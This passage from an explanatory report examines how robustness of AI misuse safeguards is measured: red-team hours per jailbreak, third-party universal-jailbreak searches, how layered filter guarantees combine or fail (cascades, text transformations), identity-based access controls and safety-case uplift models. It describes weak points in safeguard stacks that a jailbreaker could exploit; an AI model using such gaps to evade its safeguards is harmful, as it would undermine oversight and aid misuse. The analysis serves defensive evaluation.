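The time needed to break a safeguard also depends on the testers' access. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without certain guardrails, internal policy documents and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others. An equally skilled outsider without this help would probably need more time. But thousands of outsiders can try for months, and only one of them has to succeed and publish the method. Testers broke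 the first system in UK AISI's comparison in ten minutes because someone had already published a method that worked.

Developers should publish both the total hours participants spent per jailbreak found and the hours a successful attacker needed. For the last stack that Cunningham and colleagues tested, participants spent 1,736 hours in total and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took its finder 30 hours.

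The 3/n bound can be applied to hours only if jailbreaks are found at a constant rate, and they probably aren't. At a constant rate, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak would show, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes the crowd at least 1,570 hours on average. But if participants in the public demo had been equally likely to succeed on any of the seven days, the chance that all four successes would fall in the last two would be less than 1%. The participants may have learned from their failures, which would bear on the question that Littlewood and colleagues left open in 1993. They may also have tried harder because Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day.

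A failure to find a jailbreak therefore applies only to the search that was run. FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it puts the cost for those models above $14,200. That is a lower limit for FAR.AI's method, which combines publicly documented techniques, and FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling".

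The results for GPT-5.6 depended heavily on who searched for jailbreaks. Penligent, a security company, cites OpenAI's system card as saying that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI's zero after launch doesn't show that UK AISI was wrong, because FAR.AI's search was more basic and came after the fixes. UK AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of the earlier GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious query that OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

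### Guarantees for every input

A guarantee is a claim of worst-case robustness, so it requires a proof or an exhaustive check of a set small enough to list.

Guarantees combine easily under a pure veto rule if every layer receives the same request. If layer 1 provably blocks every request in the set B1, layer 2 every request in B2 and layer 3 every request in B3, the stack provably blocks every request in the union of the three sets:

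B1 ∪ B2 ∪ B3

If a request belongs to a layer's set, that layer stops it, whatever the other layers do. The rule doesn't use probabilities or require the layers to be independent. In the three-filter example, the union of the sets contains every wording except the ten from 7770 to 7779. A layer adds nothing to the union if its developer can't prove anything about it, even if it caught 99% of harmful requests in a test.

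Proving something useful about language is difficult. A text-pattern rule blocks every command that contains the pattern, and a length limit blocks every request above a certain size. Nobody can list all harmful requests in the same way, so the requests that can be proven blocked are usually defined by their wording, not their meaning. Schneier argues more broadly that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, although developers are getting much better at stopping it in specific cases.

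The union rule fails if a layer changes the text that later layers receive. Suppose a cleaning step between filters B and C replaces every 9 with a 7. Filter C still blocks every wording it receives unless its third digit is 7. If an attacker sends 7790, it passes filters A and B, the cleaning step changes it to 7770, and it then passes filter C. Twenty wordings now pass instead of ten, although each filter still does what its developer proved.

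If the earlier layers turn a request x into t(x), a later layer's guarantee covers x only if t(x) lies in that layer's blocked set, so the developer also has to prove something about the transformation. Rewriting a prompt, translating it, decoding it or adding a prefix can cause this problem, and two layers in Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack altered either the prompt or the answer. One solution is to let every vetoing layer read the original text as well as the altered version.

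An output filter needs a separate claim because it judges answers, not requests. Its developer might prove that no answer containing a certain string reaches the user. This guarantee holds for every request, but it doesn't identify any requests that the stack blocks. It also depends on the software that blocks the answers the filter rejects. The fault that let 128 tokens through in Anthropic's prototype would have broken such a guarantee even if the filter had been perfect.

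Some stacks don't use a veto rule. In the last stack that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second filter. The stack refuses a request only if the probe flags it and a weighted average of both scores is then high enough, so any request the probe misses gets through. If both stages of a cascade must flag a request to block it, the provable set is the intersection of B1 and B2, not their union. Two stages that each miss 1% would together miss between 1% and 2% of requests, whereas multiplication gives 0.01%. Developers accept this because it saves money and avoids refusals. The safeguards in Cunningham and colleagues' last stack cost 3.5% as much to run as the older two-filter design.

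### Controls that don't depend on the attacker's text

The strongest guarantees come from controls that the attacker's words can't influence. An agent with no means of sending email can't send any, whatever instructions a web page contains. A daily limit caps the number of requests regardless of their content. A company can also withhold a dangerous capability from anyone whose identity it hasn't checked. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that OpenAI uses tiered access of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, with a programme called Daybreak for vetted defenders.

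Under the union rule, a control that blocks unverified accounts adds every request from those accounts, in any wording, to the set the stack blocks. This guarantee covers all wordings but not everything an attacker might do, such as using a stolen account, forging documents or persuading a vetted person to help.

Account bans are a mixed case. If the company bans people after a number of blocked requests, the limit doesn't depend on the text, but the count depends on which requests the filters flag, so someone who never triggers a filter never approaches the limit. Training a model to refuse more requests from users whom the company has flagged, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, is also mixed. The flag comes from outside the conversation, but the model's decision still depends on the text of the request.

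### Combining the claims in a safety case

None of these claims directly establishes whether a deployed model is safe enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For misuse, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes inability cases, which are arguments that the model couldn't give dangerous help even if it tried, from control cases, which are arguments that safeguards prevent the misuse of a model that could.

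*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a control case in which a hypothetical developer wants to show that the expected harm from novices stays below a threshold. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Members of a red team then attack the combined safeguards, and the developer records how many requests each member gets fulfilled over time. Account bans would interrupt this work, so a separate red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. The developer adds that time for every ban the first team would have received.

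The developer converts these hours into risk with an *uplift model*, which estimates how much the assistant increases the chance that someone succeeds. Let Q be the number of requests per day that a novice would make without safeguards, and E(r) the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. Then:

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

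Suppose a novice needs 200 answers and would get ten a day, so the project takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards for 200 requests adds 40 days, reaching the same chance of success takes 60 days. If half of the people who start would persist for 20 days but only one in ten would persist for 60, the safeguards cut the number who get that far to a fifth. This estimate uses only the effort needed to get past the whole stack, so it doesn't require multiplying the layers' miss rates.

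Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, E(r) may fall almost to zero. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release, and simulate what happens if the safeguards suddenly fail. With their example settings, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so the developer has enough time if it can fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month. They say the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen within days.

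The main weakness is that many inputs are expert judgements, including the number of attempts per year and how long novices persist. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and their paper does not use it to support a real decision. Its advantage is that critics can see which assumption to dispute.

Sharma and colleagues return to multiplication in a simpler calculation, which they describe as illustrative. They model a weapon project as a series of steps and assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, independently of the others. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step project is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But a universal jailbreak works on nearly every question, so an attacker who has one would succeed at nearly all the steps. The model therefore holds at best for attackers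 who don't have one.

### Rewriting "one request in a million"

Suppose a developer claims that each of three layers stops 99% of harmful requests, so one request in a million gets through. If the developer has only tested each layer separately on the same kind of request, the evidence supports a much weaker claim, that at most about 1% of such requests get through. The table gives example wording for each kind of claim, with invented results.

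| Kind of claim | What the developer could write | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate on stated traffic | "None of 3 million harmful requests drawn from last year's traffic got past the stack, so with 95% confidence at most one in a million such requests does." | Independent samples, a run of the whole stack on each one, and a check of the grader's errors |
| Success within k attempts | "An automated attacker that saw every refusal and had 100 attempts per request succeeded on 12 of 400 requests." | An attack designed for this stack, every attempt counted, and results at 100 attempts, not only at one |
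| Effort of a stated red team | "Twenty paid experts who knew the stack's design spent 2,000 hours on it in March. They found two universal jailbreaks, the quicker one after 25 hours." | Records of skill, access, pay and hours, and a list of everything found, including faults outside the filters |
| Guarantee for every input | "No request from an account without a verified identity reaches the model, whatever its wording." | A proof or a complete check of the access rule, and tests that the deployed software enforces it on every route to the model |

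Only the first version keeps the figure of one in a million, and supporting it takes about 3 million harmful requests with no misses. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the developer would have to examine about 30 billion requests to find that many. With 3,000 harmful requests and no misses, the developer could claim a miss rate no lower than one in 1,000. Finding those 3,000 would still require examining about 30 million requests.

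The claims about attempts and effort also need a date and a version number. If a participant publishes one of the two universal jailbreaks in April, the developer can still truthfully report the 2,000 hours from March, but the next attacker may need only minutes.
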